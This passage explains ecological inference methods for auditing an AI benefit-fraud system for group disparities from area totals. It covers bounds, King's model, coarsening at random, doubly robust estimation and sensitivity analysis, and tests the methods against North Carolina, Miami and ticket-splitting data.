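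These records are a poor guide to the size of the gap. They show vaccination rates of roughly 15% to 32%, while the county data imply that well over half of residents had a dose. Presumably many people got their doses at pharmacies or public sites, and their doctors' records were never updated. If that happened more in rural Republican counties, part of the apparent contextual effect is an artefact of record-keeping. This problem affects the comparison of neighbours less. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be unrepresentative and that party registration is not the same as a vote. They found similar results with other matching rules and after reweighting the sample to each county's known party make-up. They argue that an auxiliary sample can be good enough to establish a sign even when it could not answer the main question.

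Assuming only the sign of the within-county gap gives a range of −77.4 to −5.5 points, 45% narrower than the plain bounds. Assuming only the sign of the contextual effect gives −47.9 to +52.8, 22% narrower than the plain bounds. Assuming that the two share a sign gives −47.9 to −5.5, 67% narrower than the plain bounds. Allowing for sampling error widens this last range to between −51.8 and −5.1.

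The direction is then clear, but the size could be anywhere between 5 and 48 points. The range is this wide because segregation is weak in the county data. Gamma, the ratio of the lower end of the range to the upper end, is only about 0.11 there, compared with 0.37 in the invented city.

If the signs also match within every county, the method gives ranges for single counties, using the slope among counties with a similar make-up. In Contra Costa County, California, the rate was between 50% and 77% for Republican voters and between 77% and 87% for Democratic voters. In Galveston County, Texas, the ranges were 36% to 57% and 57% to 89%. In the invented city, the same reasoning would put the flag rate in Area 4 at 14% to 15% for minority residents and 5% to 14% for the others. This local assumption is considerably stronger than assuming a shared sign across the whole city, because it allows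 no exceptions in particular areas.

### Defending a shared sign for an AI system

A shared sign is most plausible when the same disadvantage operates both within areas and between them. Suppose the fraud system penalises irregular income. Both signs are positive if minority residents have irregular income more often than their neighbours, and if people of every group have it more often in areas with a large minority population. A system trained on past investigations could produce the same pattern if investigators singled out minority claimants and also concentrated on minority areas. The model may then have learned to penalise both a personal trait, such as needing an interpreter, and an address.

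An account like this needs evidence. A list of the system's inputs is a start, but a random sample of flagged people, with each person's area and group, would be better, and it requires much less data than a full set of records. Minority residents make up 60% of Area 3, so if they make up more than 60% of the people flagged there, they are flagged at a higher rate than their neighbours. The auditor can also use the sample with the area totals to estimate each group's flag rate in each area and see whether those rates rise with the minority share. Complaints would be a bad substitute, because some groups may complain more readily than others.

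The assumption would fail for a system with local quotas. Suppose each area's benefits office can investigate 100 people, so the system ranks residents within each area and flags the top 100. Suppose also that the ranking is biased, so that in every area the flag rate is 10 percentage points higher for minority residents than for their neighbours.

| | Minority flagged | Others flagged | Minority rate | Other rate |
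|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 19 | 81 | 19% | 9% |
| Area 2 | 51 | 49 | 17% | 7% |
| Area 3 | 84 | 16 | 14% | 4% |
| Area 4 | 99 | 1 | 11% | 1% |
| City | 253 | 147 | 13.3% | 7.0% |

The true group gap is 6.3 points. But every area has a flag rate of exactly 10%, so the slope is zero, and regression and the neighbourhood model both estimate a gap of zero. The shared-sign range also contains only zero. The range is wrong because the contextual effect is negative here. Where there are more minority residents, more of the people competing for the 100 places have inflated scores, so everyone's chance of a flag falls. An auditor who relied on the shared-sign assumption would clear a system that discriminates in every area.

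Quotas of this kind are plausible wherever staff or budgets limit how many cases each office can handle. An auditor should ask how the system distributes its decisions among areas before assuming anything about signs.

### Letting each group's rate follow a straight line

Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, use rates of exactly this form as a worked example, and their method handles it better. They make no assumption about signs. Each group's rate may rise or fall with the minority share, provided that on average it follows a straight line:

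*b*ᵢ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*ᵢ

This is the assumption of linear contextual effects. Goodman's regression is the special case in which *b*₁ and *w*₁ are both zero. Substituting the two lines into the accounting identity gives a curve:

*y* = *w*₀ + (*b*₀ − *w*₀ + *w*₁)*x* + (*b*₁ − *w*₁)*x*²

Fitting this curve to the area totals yields three coefficients, but the two lines have four unknowns, so one unknown remains free. Earlier researchers picked a value for *w*₁, such as zero. Jiang and colleagues instead work out which values are possible. If the line for the other residents is too steep in either direction, it falls outside the Duncan–Davis bounds at some minority share, and they can rule it out. Each remaining value of *w*₁ implies a group gap.

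In the original city, the area totals follow the line 5% + 10%*x*, and the gap is 10 − 0.632*w*₁ points. If the straight lines hold at every minority share from 0% to 100%, two limits apply to *w*₁. The other residents' rate cannot be negative as the minority share approaches 100%, so *w*₁ is at least −5 points. The minority rate cannot be negative as the minority share approaches 0%, so *w*₁ is at most 15 points. The gap therefore lies between +0.5 and +13.2 points, which is just enough to show that minority residents fare worse.

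That conclusion is fragile, because the city has no area with a minority share below 10% or above 90%. If the auditor assumes straight lines only between those shares, the range becomes −0.5 to +13.5 points, and the direction of the disparity is again uncertain. A real application would also need far more than four areas, because Jiang and colleagues' theory relies on chance variation averaging out over many areas. They widen their ranges to allow for the variation that remains.

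For the quota system, assuming straight lines from 0% to 100% gives a gap between −6.3 and +6.3 points. The true gap is at one end of that range. The auditor would not learn which group fares worse, but would avoid wrongly concluding that there is no gap.

The method includes a partial check on its straight-line assumption. If no value of *w*₁ produces a result consistent with the plain bounds, the assumption must be wrong, and the auditor goes back to those bounds. In the journal version of *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2019) applied the method with this safeguard to 8,430 datasets whose true answers are known. But passing the check does not prove that the lines are straight. The 2018 version includes an example in which both groups' rates follow curves that cancel out in the totals. The true rate can then lie outside the range, and no test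 on the area data could reveal this.

Local quotas make the curves cancel exactly, because they keep the flag rate in every area at 10%, whatever happens to the two groups inside it. Jiang and colleagues regard such cases as rare because they expect exact cancellation only by chance. If the system flagged minority residents at four times their neighbours' rate in each area, instead of 10 points above it, the true gap would be 8.7 points. The area totals would not change, so the range would still end at 6.3.

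## Statistical models and control for confounders

Ranges this wide are seldom enough to settle a dispute, so most practitioners of ecological inference use statistical models that give one estimate for each group, with a margin of error. The best known of these models, from King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), combines the Duncan–Davis bounds with Goodman's regression.

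### King's model

For Area 4, the accounting identity is 14% = 0.9*b* + 0.1*w*, which rearranges to *w* = 140% − 9*b*. The pairs of rates that fit Area 4's totals form a straight line on a plot with the minority flag rate (*b*) on the horizontal axis and the other residents' rate (*w*) on the vertical axis, each from 0% to 100%. The line runs from *b* = 4.4%, *w* = 100% to *b* = 15.6%, *w* = 0%, and these end points give the bounds on each rate. The true pair is a single point somewhere on the line, and each of the other areas has its own line. King calls this a tomography plot, after the medical scans that reconstruct the inside of a body from X-rays taken at many angles.

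The model uses the other areas to choose a point on each area's line. It assumes that all the pairs of rates come from one normal (bell-shaped) distribution over the square, truncated at the edges to keep every rate between 0% and 100%. Five numbers describe this distribution: the average and spread of each rate, and the correlation between the two rates. The software searches for the five numbers that best fit the published totals. The most likely pair for an area is then the point where its line passes closest to the distribution's peak.

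Suppose the city belongs to a region of several hundred areas, in which the average flag rates are 15% for minority residents and 5% for others. In one area, half the residents belong to the minority, so these averages predict a flag rate of 10%, but the system flagged 16%. The model has to raise the two groups' estimates so that they average 16%. In the simple case without truncation, which Kuriwaki and McCartan work out, the size of each increase depends on how much each group's rate varies across areas. If both rates vary equally and independently, the estimates are 21% for minority residents and 11% for others. If the minority rate has twice the standard deviation of the other, they are 24.6% and 7.4%.

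This improves on ordinary regression because it gives each area its own estimates, and those estimates are always possible. But the model draws every area's pair of rates from the same distribution, whatever the area's minority share, so it still assumes no contextual effect. In the invented city, all four lines cross at 15% and 5% because the four areas lie exactly on the regression line. The model's distribution would peak there, and it would give regression's answer for every area with very little uncertainty, although the totals fit the reversal equally well.

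King shows the danger with 75 artificial areas. He reassigned the true pairs of rates among them so that areas with high rates also had high minority shares. The model's distribution then missed most of the true pairs, and he concedes that no method could tell the two data sets apart without outside knowledge. He still considers the model robust in many real applications, since the bounds limit how wrong an estimate can be. *If the Assumption Fits*, a critique of the model, replies that such bounds were already known and are rarely narrow enough to support an interesting claim. If so, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed distribution.

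The model also treats areas as independent of one another once their minority shares are known, which is doubtful when neighbouring areas share a benefits office. In King's simulations with 100 areas and strong dependence, the estimates were right on average, but the model's standard error was 0.9 points while the estimates varied by 2.2.

### More than two groups or outcomes

An audit may involve four ethnic groups and three outcomes, such as cleared, investigated and benefits stopped. The truncated normal distribution is very hard to compute for tables of that size, so Rosen, Jiang and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference for Ecological Inference*, model the number of people with each outcome instead. They treat each area's counts as random draws, where the probability of each outcome is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the area's population.

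Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that if a system flagged everyone in one group and nobody in another group of equal size, the count model would still give every resident of the area the same 50% chance of a flag. A later model by Greiner and Quinn avoids this by drawing the counts separately for each group. *Exit polling and racial bloc voting* (2011) notes that each added racial group brings more parameters and makes the model harder to fit. In both count models, the average outcome is still a linear function of the group shares, and both need the same assumption about contextual effects as regression does.

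Another kind of count model suits an auditor who has a list of individuals but only totals for the outcome. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, models each voter's probability of choosing a candidate as a function of the voter's recorded characteristics, and estimates the coefficients that best reproduce the tally in each precinct. An auditor could do the same with a list of claimants and the number flagged in each area, provided that claimants with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of being flagged wherever they live.

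### Coarsening at random

Kuriwaki and McCartan start from a weaker assumption. A group's rate may differ between areas, but among areas that are alike on measured covariates, it must not depend on the group's share of the population. They call this coarsening at random, where "coarsening" is the loss of detail when individual records become area averages. With *z*ᵢ for an area's covariates and *n*ᵢ for its population, the condition for the minority rate is

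E[*b*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ] = E[*b*ᵢ | *z*ᵢ]

and the same must hold for *w*ᵢ. In words, once the auditor knows the covariates, learning an area's minority share or its size does not change the rate to expect for either group. Regression and King's basic model correspond to the special case with no covariates, which is hard to believe in most applications. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, a more technical paper by the same pair, give the example of air pollution. Without covariates, low-income residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana would have to breathe equally polluted air on average.

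The assumption has a close parallel in causal inference. Each patient in a drug trial has one outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers see only one of them. Similarly, an area has two flag rates, *b* for minority residents and *w* for everyone else, but the auditor sees only their mixture. One can think of *b* as the flag rate the area would have if all its residents belonged to the minority and the system treated them as it now treats the area's minority residents. The minority share then corresponds to the drug. If researchers assign the drug at random, they can simply compare average outcomes, and ecological regression is the equivalent comparison for areas. If doctors choose who receives the drug, researchers have to compare patients who are alike in age, health and so on. An auditor likewise has to compare similar areas, because nobody assigned people to neighbourhoods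 at random.

In an audit, a confounder is related both to an area's minority share and to the flag rate within a group, just as a confounder in a drug study is related both to who receives the drug and to how patients fare. Neither auditors nor drug researchers can ever be sure that they have measured every confounder.

One advantage of area data is that, if coarsening at random holds, the accounting identity makes the flag rate linear in the minority share among areas with the same covariates. The auditor therefore has to choose a functional form for covariates such as income or housing, but not for the group share.

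Much of this is old. Goodman considered covariates in 1959. Imai, Lu and Strauss (2008), in *Bayesian and Likelihood Inference for 2 x 2 Ecological Tables*, treated ecological inference as a missing-data problem and distinguished contextual effects from errors in the assumed distribution. Kuriwaki and McCartan state the condition without assuming a particular distribution.

### Adjusting for a covariate

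Suppose the invented city has two benefits offices. The North office handles Area 1, the South office handles Area 4, and they split Areas 2 and 3. The city publishes separate totals for each part.

| Office | Part of the city | Residents | Minority residents | Minority share | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Area 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 60 | 6.0% |
| North | Area 2, north | 750 | 200 | 26.7% | 50 | 6.7% |
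| North | Area 3, north | 375 | 225 | 60% | 30 | 8.0% |
| South | Area 2, south | 250 | 100 | 40% | 30 | 12.0% |
| South | Area 3, south | 625 | 375 | 60% | 80 | 12.8% |
| South | Area 4 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 140 | 14.0% |

The four areas' totals are the same as before. Ordinary regression on these six rows, ignoring the offices, gives a gap of 10.3 points.

Kuriwaki and McCartan's procedure begins with a regression that interacts each covariate with each group's share, so that the covariate can affect the two groups differently. With a single binary covariate, this is the same as fitting a separate line for each office. In both offices the flag rate is a constant plus 4 points times the minority share, and the constant is 5.6% in the North and 10.4% in the South.

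The auditor then keeps the office the same and predicts the flag rate in each part of the city for two hypothetical areas, one where every resident belongs to the minority group and one where none do. The all-minority area has a predicted rate of 9.6% in the North and 14.4% in the South, compared with 5.6% and 10.4% for the area with no minority residents.

Finally, the auditor averages the predictions for each group, weighting them by that group's population. Of the 1,900 minority residents, 525 deal with the North office and 1,375 with the South, so their average rate is 13.1%. Of the 2,100 others, 1,600 deal with the North and 500 with the South, which gives 6.7%. The group gap is 6.3 points.

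This estimate is 4 points lower than the one from the regression that did not control for office. The South office has higher flag rates for both groups and serves most of the minority group, so the earlier estimate of the gap included that contextual effect. The new estimate is right if no contextual effect remains among areas served by the same office.

### A doubly robust estimator

A real audit might need a dozen covariates, some of them with curved effects. A regression flexible enough to handle them has hundreds of terms and would fit noise, so analysts add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. The shrinking introduces a bias of its own. McCartan and Kuriwaki's estimator adds a correction for it. With *m* areas, the minority rate is

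(1/*m*) Σ [ *b̂*(*z*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ × (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ) ]

The first product follows the procedure above. *b̂*(*z*ᵢ) is the predicted rate for an all-minority area with covariates *z*ᵢ, and *u*ᵢ is the area's minority population relative to the average area's. The second product is the regression's error in each area (the actual flag rate minus the predicted one) multiplied by a weight *a*ᵢ. The researchers choose the weights so that a weighted average of the areas' flag rates would recover the minority rate even without a regression. Roughly, the weights are positive for areas with more minority residents than their covariates predict and negative for areas with fewer.

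The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the regression or the weights are right. In the two-office example the regression fits all six rows exactly, so the correction is zero and the gap stays at 6.3 points.

Double robustness protects against a regression with the wrong functional form but not against a missing confounder, because both parts of the formula rely on coarsening at random. In McCartan and Kuriwaki's simulations, where that assumption was true, the doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary regression with covariates and 5.4 for regression without them. The covariates accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The doubly robust estimator had a clearer advantage in its 95% intervals, which contained the truth 99% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary regression with covariates.

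### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

Since nobody can prove that the list of covariates is complete, McCartan and Kuriwaki adapt a sensitivity analysis from causal inference. It limits the bias that one unmeasured variable could cause:

|bias| ≤ ρ × *S* × *C*ʸ × *C*ˣ

*C*ʸ measures how much of the remaining variation in flag rates the missing variable would explain. *C*ˣ measures how much the missing variable would change the weights *a*ᵢ. That change depends roughly on how well the variable predicts the areas' group shares beyond what the covariates predict. The auditor can estimate the scale factor *S* from the data and set the correlation ρ to 1 for the worst case. The auditor can then calculate how large *C*ʸ and *C*ˣ would have to be to reduce the estimated gap to zero.

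The researchers apply this to fine-particle pollution in 31,853 ZIP code areas. They estimate that among people earning under $20,000, non-white residents were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre more than white residents. A missing variable could erase that difference if it accounted for as little as 3.14% on both measures. To judge whether such a variable is plausible, they leave out each known covariate in turn and calculate how strong a confounder it would have been. Omitting education, poverty, population density or urban location would probably not have changed the sign of the estimate. Omitting latitude and longitude could have caused a bias about twenty times the size of the estimated difference, so an auditor should worry about other variables that differ by region. These comparisons are only a guide, because a missing variable can be a stronger confounder than any measured one.

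In the four-area city, the formula would wrongly suggest that the limit on the bias is zero, because the regression line fits perfectly and *S* is therefore zero. The formula applies only if some variation in minority shares would remain after accounting for the missing variable. In the reversal, both groups' rates change in step with the minority share itself, so no variation would remain.

McCartan and Kuriwaki also propose a test of coarsening at random, which checks for curves where the assumption implies a straight line. They recommend relying mainly on the sensitivity analysis, because the test can miss violations and does not measure the bias caused by the violations it detects. The reversal would pass the test because its totals follow a straight line.

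### Where the estimates break

The procedure estimates the flag rate for an all-minority area, but the data usually contain no such area, so the estimates extrapolate. Adding covariates can make this worse. In the two-office example, no part of the North has a minority share above 60%, but the procedure must predict the rate at 100%. If the system had flagged three more people in the northern part of Area 3, the predicted flag rate for minority residents in the North would rise from 9.6% to 10.9%, adding about seven people to the estimated number of flagged minority residents.

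Extrapolation is most severe for groups that live evenly mixed with everyone else. Suppose the share of women ranges from 48% to 52% across a city's areas, and the flag rate is 0.2 percentage points higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. A regression would extrapolate this difference to a 5-point gap between women and men. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates of the gender gap in elections are typically unstable for this reason. Area data are therefore poorly suited to auditing an AI system for sex discrimination.

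A few unusual areas can also dominate the result, especially if their group shares are extreme. Suppose investigators carried out a one-off sweep of Area 4 that treated both groups alike and raised the area's flag rate from 14% to 23%. The true city-wide gap would rise by 3.8 points, because most residents of Area 4 belong to the minority, but the regression estimate would rise by 10.4 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan added one such outlier to 20 simulated precincts and pushed the regression estimate more than 40 points from the truth. King's model did only somewhat better. Adding a covariate that marked the unusual precinct brought the estimate back to within a few points of the truth. An auditor should therefore find out what is different about an influential area before deciding what to do with it.

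Controlling for covariates can also remove the variation that the method needs. For the Wallace vote, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties with similar shares, it is more plausible that white support for Wallace did not depend on the Black share of the population. But the 1860 share predicts the Black share so well that little variation is left, and the estimates become very unstable. The same would happen in the invented city if every area in the North had a minority share of 20% and every area in the South had 80%. The auditor could not then separate the effect of the office from the gap between groups.

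### Choosing covariates for an AI system

The covariates an auditor needs are those related both to an area's group shares and to the flag rates within a group. A variable that predicts flags very well but has no connection with where minority residents live can be left out without causing bias. For the fraud system, a sensible list would include:

- the share of residents who claim each type of benefit, since people who claim nothing may be much less likely to be flagged
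- income, irregular work, household size, age, language and housing
- the office that handles the claims, its staffing and the quality of its records
- the number of past investigations, if the system learned from them
- the date when the system came into use in each area
- the area's population, if large and small areas may have different rates.

The system's documentation is the best place to start, because the system's inputs are the most likely reasons for flag rates to differ between areas. If the auditor has individual-level data on some of these inputs, McCartan and Kuriwaki suggest turning them into area covariates, such as a table of age by sex for each area.

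Adding covariates would not fix an audit of the system with local quotas, because its flag rates depend on the minority share itself. Controlling for the minority share would remove the variation needed to estimate the gap.

### Total and unexplained disparity

In the two-office example, minority residents' flag rate is 6.3 points higher than other residents' across the city, but 4 points higher among people who deal with the same office. The other 2.3 points arise because minority residents mostly deal with the South office, where both groups have higher flag rates.

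If the system uses the office as an input, those 2.3 points are part of its impact on the minority. An auditor who reports only the 4 points has replaced the total disparity with the disparity that the office does not explain. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this error included-variable bias. They quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who pointed out that in *Griggs*, controlling for whether applicants had a high school diploma would have shrunk the racial gap in hiring, even though the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged. Redlining, the refusal of mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, is a starker case because an analysis that controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

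The auditor still needs to include the office in the regression, because omitting it would bring back the contextual effect and the estimate of 10.3 points. The last step of the procedure averages over the offices that each group actually deals with, so the result is still the total disparity. King made the same point about *Gingles*, where the Supreme Court had rejected controls for the consequences of race. He argued that covariates need not change the quantity being estimated if the analyst averages over them afterwards. Since *Callais*, with its control for party, the courts want the difference that the controls leave unexplained instead of the total disparity.

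Some of the total disparity may be justified, because a fair system would flag more claims at the South office if they really contained more fraud. Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for each person's estimated risk, which in the fraud system is the chance that an investigation would find fraud, instead of for every available variable. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Among people with a similar estimated chance of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and the disparities were substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for all available variables. To apply this to the fraud system, an auditor would need individual records of what the investigations found, which totals of flags by area do not contain.

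## Tests of the methods where the truth is known

An auditor cannot tell from area totals whether a group's outcomes vary with its share of an area's population. But a few public records give the group, outcome and area of every individual. Researchers can total these records by area, run a method on the totals alone and compare the estimate with the true figure. Most such tests use elections, because some American states publish voter lists that include race.

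### Party registration in North Carolina

Kuriwaki and McCartan used North Carolina's voter file, which lists about 5.1 million people with their self-reported race, party registration and precinct. They added it up into totals for 2,465 precincts and tried to recover the share of each racial group registered as Democrats. They compared ecological regression, King's model, the count model of Rosen and colleagues, and their own doubly robust estimator. Only the doubly robust estimator used covariates: education, age, income, population density, and distance to a large city or university.

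| Registered Democrats | White | Black | Hispanic | Black–White gap | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Ecological regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 67.3 | −9.4 |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| Count model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 12.3% | 65.5 | −5.5 |
| Doubly robust, with covariates | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% | 66.6 | 11.1 |

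All four methods correctly show that Black voters are far more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats, but they overstate the gap by 11 to 18 points. Kuriwaki and McCartan attribute this partly to where Black voters live. Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be registered Democrats than those in mixed precincts. Regression extrapolates to a precinct that is 100% Black, so the precincts closest to 100% influence the estimate most. Only 17 of the 2,465 precincts are more than 90% Black, and most Black voters live in the others.

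The covariates did little to correct this. The doubly robust estimate of the Black–White gap is about 5 points closer to the truth than King's, but plain regression without covariates comes within a point of the doubly robust estimate. Distance from a city should be a useful covariate, since White and Hispanic voters in urban centres are less Republican than those farther out. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that it helped little because precincts at similar distances do not differ much in racial make-up.

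Covariates made much more difference for Hispanic voters, who are only 5% of the file. In both regression and the count model, Hispanic voters appear less likely than White voters to be Democrats, when they are actually more likely. King's model gets the direction right but puts the gap at five times its true size. No precinct is more than 27% Hispanic, so every method has to extrapolate a long way. If the most Hispanic precincts were about 7 points less Democratic for some unrelated reason, that alone could produce regression's error of 25 points. The doubly robust estimate is close to the truth, but this may be partly luck, because the same method estimates that 64% of Hispanic voters are registered with neither major party, when the true figure is 49%.

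The count model was also sensitive to how the researchers grouped the parties. The table combines the Libertarians, 0.6% of registrants, with unaffiliated voters. When the researchers made the Libertarians a separate category, the estimated share of Black voters registered as Democrats fell from 83% to 42%, and the Black–White gap fell from 65.5 points to 14.5. An auditor might innocently make the same kind of change by separating a rare outcome, such as "benefits stopped", from the more common "investigated".

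### Better results in Miami

McCartan and Kuriwaki ran a similar test on 1,759 precincts in the Miami area, estimating the share of each group's party registrants who were Republicans. Cuban origin was an obvious confounder. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants were Republicans, compared with 24% in other tracts.

Regression without covariates overestimated Republican registration by 9 points for both White and Hispanic voters, and gave negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. The regression with covariates used 16 continuous variables, including Cuban origin, income, age and past election results, and indicators for about 30 counties and subdivisions. The error fell to 2 points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. The Asian estimate improved by more than 10 points but remained imprecise. All four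 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, though the interval for White voters only just did.

This is the best evidence that covariates can correct an estimate made from area data. But past election results are an unusually good covariate for party registration, since both measure the same preferences. For a fraud system, the nearest equivalent would be each area's flag rate under an earlier system. The auditor may not have those rates, and they may reflect the same bias.

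Estimates for single areas were less accurate than those for the whole region, even with all the covariates. The typical error in a precinct was 7 points for White voters, 10 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters. Kuriwaki and McCartan also summarise an earlier study by de Benedictis-Kessner, which used voter files from five states. It found average precinct errors of around 15 points for King's model and the count model, and over 68 for regression. An auditor should therefore be very reluctant to name the areas where a system treats a group worst.

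### Ticket splitting

In a second test, Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from the 2020 election. The groups are Biden voters and Trump voters, the outcome is their vote for the House of Representatives, and the areas are precincts. The records cover all or part of 63 congressional districts, where 5.2% of these voters were ticket splitters, meaning they backed the other party's House candidate.

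Nearly all the methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting. In the available part of Wisconsin's 8th district, 16% of Biden voters chose the Republican incumbent, Michael Gallagher. Regression estimated 9%, and implied that 102% of Trump voters chose him. Across the 63 districts, regression without covariates had an average error of 3.4 points, even after the researchers limited its estimates to between 0% and 100%. That error is large, given that only about one voter in twenty splits their ticket. Covariates helped modestly, but most were available only for whole counties, which are much larger than precincts.

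The most accurate method was an older one by the Danish political scientist Søren Thomsen, which assumes that each voter's two choices come from a pair of correlated underlying preferences. It works on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which may suit rare outcomes. But it tended to underestimate ticket splitting, and it cannot use covariates or produce estimates for single areas.

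The error has the same source as in North Carolina. Both Biden and Trump voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate. Those precincts have the most influence on the regression line, so the two groups look more different than they are. As with local quotas, the confounder is the make-up of the area, so adjusting for covariates can do little to correct the error.

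### Confidence intervals that miss

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Kuriwaki and McCartan report 36 estimates with standard errors for North Carolina, covering three racial groups, three party categories and four methods. Intervals of two standard errors on either side of these estimates contain the true value in only five of the 36 cases, and in none of the nine from King's model. Regression's interval for the Hispanic Democratic share runs from 7.5% to 8.7%, but the true share is 33.2%.

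The intervals are too narrow because they allow for chance variation between areas but not for a contextual effect. Jiang and colleagues point out that a conventional interval narrows with the square root of the number of areas, while a bias stays the same size. Quadrupling the number of areas halves the interval's width but doesn't move it closer to the true value. In the invented city, where the regression line fits perfectly, the interval would have zero width.

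McCartan and Kuriwaki found the same problem in 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 areas each. They generated the data from King's own model, which should have favoured it. Without covariates, the 95% intervals from King's model contained the truth 22% of the time, and those from regression 31% of the time. With the right covariates, King's model still had only 74% coverage. Adding covariates lowered the count model's coverage from 86% to 75% and raised its typical error from 6.4 to 8.3 points.

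The doubly robust intervals were reliable in these simulations, which were designed so that coarsening at random held. In North Carolina, only two of the nine intervals contained the true value.

Even so, a survey would not necessarily serve an auditor better. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) describes an earlier comparison with registration records in which most ecological inference methods came closer to the truth than survey data did. People flagged by a fraud system may also be unwilling to answer a survey.

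### Warning signs

Without individual records, an auditor can't calculate the error but can look for signs of it. The clearest sign is an impossible estimate, such as the 102% in Wisconsin or the negative Republican registration among Black voters in North Carolina. King's model can't produce such figures, yet it had the largest error for the Black–White gap. The auditor can still check whether a group's estimates across all outcomes sum to 100%. The researchers applied King's model to each party category separately, and its three estimates for Hispanic voters sum to 114%.

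Agreement between methods is much less informative. All four estimated the Black–White gap at between 65 and 72 points, and all four estimates were too high because the same contextual effect biased them.

Sensitivity analysis was a better guide to the direction of a disparity. Kuriwaki and McCartan applied it to the Wallace vote in eleven southern states, with covariates for state, farming, education and income. The estimate still had the wrong sign, putting support for Wallace about 10 points higher among non-White voters than among White voters. But the analysis showed that leaving out the state covariate could have caused a bias of nearly 100 points, so an auditor would have had good reason to distrust the result. In North Carolina, leaving out any one covariate would have changed the estimate by less than 10 points. The researchers correctly concluded that the large racial gap there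 was real, though it was 12 points smaller than they had estimated.

### Thousands of datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested their straight-line method, which gives a range instead of a single estimate, on far more data than anyone before them. Of their 8,430 datasets, 88% passed their check. For these, the range was on average 44% narrower than the plain Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the true value about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, they kept the plain bounds, which always contain the true value.

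For the minority flag rate in the invented city, a range 44% narrower than the plain bounds would still be about 10 points wide.

The 2018 version of the study used 459 datasets and shows how much wider the ranges must be to be more reliable. The data include American deaths by sex and race, literacy by race in 1910, and school attendance by sex in India. The deaths come closest here to a health test, and none of the named sources is a set of lending or policing records. In 289 datasets, the range passed a basic check, mainly that it overlapped the plain bounds. The researchers then widened these ranges by different amounts to allow for chance.

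| Nominal confidence | Ranges containing the truth | Average width, as a share of the plain bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 43% |
| 69% | 94% | 60% |
| 84% | 96% | 71% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 85% |

These ranges contain the truth more often than their nominal confidence level implies, whereas the North Carolina intervals contained it far less often. They already allow for a contextual effect, and the extra margin assumes close to the worst case for chance variation. Jiang and colleagues increased the share of ranges containing the truth by also dropping datasets whose plain bounds were more than 70 points wide. At 69% nominal confidence, only 4 of the remaining 181 ranges missed the truth. They chose the 70-point limit using a random part of their data, so it may work less well elsewhere.

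At the 69% level, most of the misses in the larger set came from data on men and women, whose proportions vary too little between areas for area data to separate them well.

The 99% is the success rate for a particular collection of datasets, much of it from a few censuses and registers, and not the chance that an auditor's own range is right. The smallest dataset in the 2018 version had 145 areas, more than many city audits would have. The test also concerns one group's rate, not the gap between groups, and a correct range for that rate may not show which group fares worse.

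### From voters to people scored by an AI system

Suppose the invented city's files showed the same pattern as in North Carolina, with both groups' rates rising where the minority is more concentrated.

| | Minority flagged | Others flagged | Minority rate | Other rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 9 | 51 | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Area 2 | 33 | 47 | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Area 3 | 76 | 34 | 12.7% | 8.5% |
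| Area 4 | 129 | 11 | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| City | 247 | 143 | 13.0% | 6.8% |

The true gap is 6.2 points, and regression overstates it by 3.8. It puts the minority rate too high, at 15%, and the other rate too low, at 5%, just as it did for Black and White Democrats.

Regression does not always exaggerate the gap. In both election tests, people were more typical of their group where the group was more concentrated. But under the local quotas described earlier, a minority resident's chance of being flagged falls as the minority share rises, and regression misses the gap entirely. The auditor therefore has to work out how the system's treatment of a group changes with the group's concentration before deciding whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

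The tests are a poor guide to the size of the error in an audit of an AI system. Voters choose a party for reasons that have built up over decades, perhaps under the influence of their neighbours. A fraud system calculates a score from a fixed list of inputs. The contextual effect may be small if those inputs exclude address and anything closely related to it, but if the system gives address a lot of weight, the effect could be larger than any in the voter files. The outcomes also differ in how common they are. Nearly three-quarters of Black voters in North Carolina were registered Democrats, while the invented system flags fewer than one resident in ten. Ticket splitting is closer to that rate, and the average error in estimating it was 3.4 points, more than half the quantity the researchers wanted to measure.

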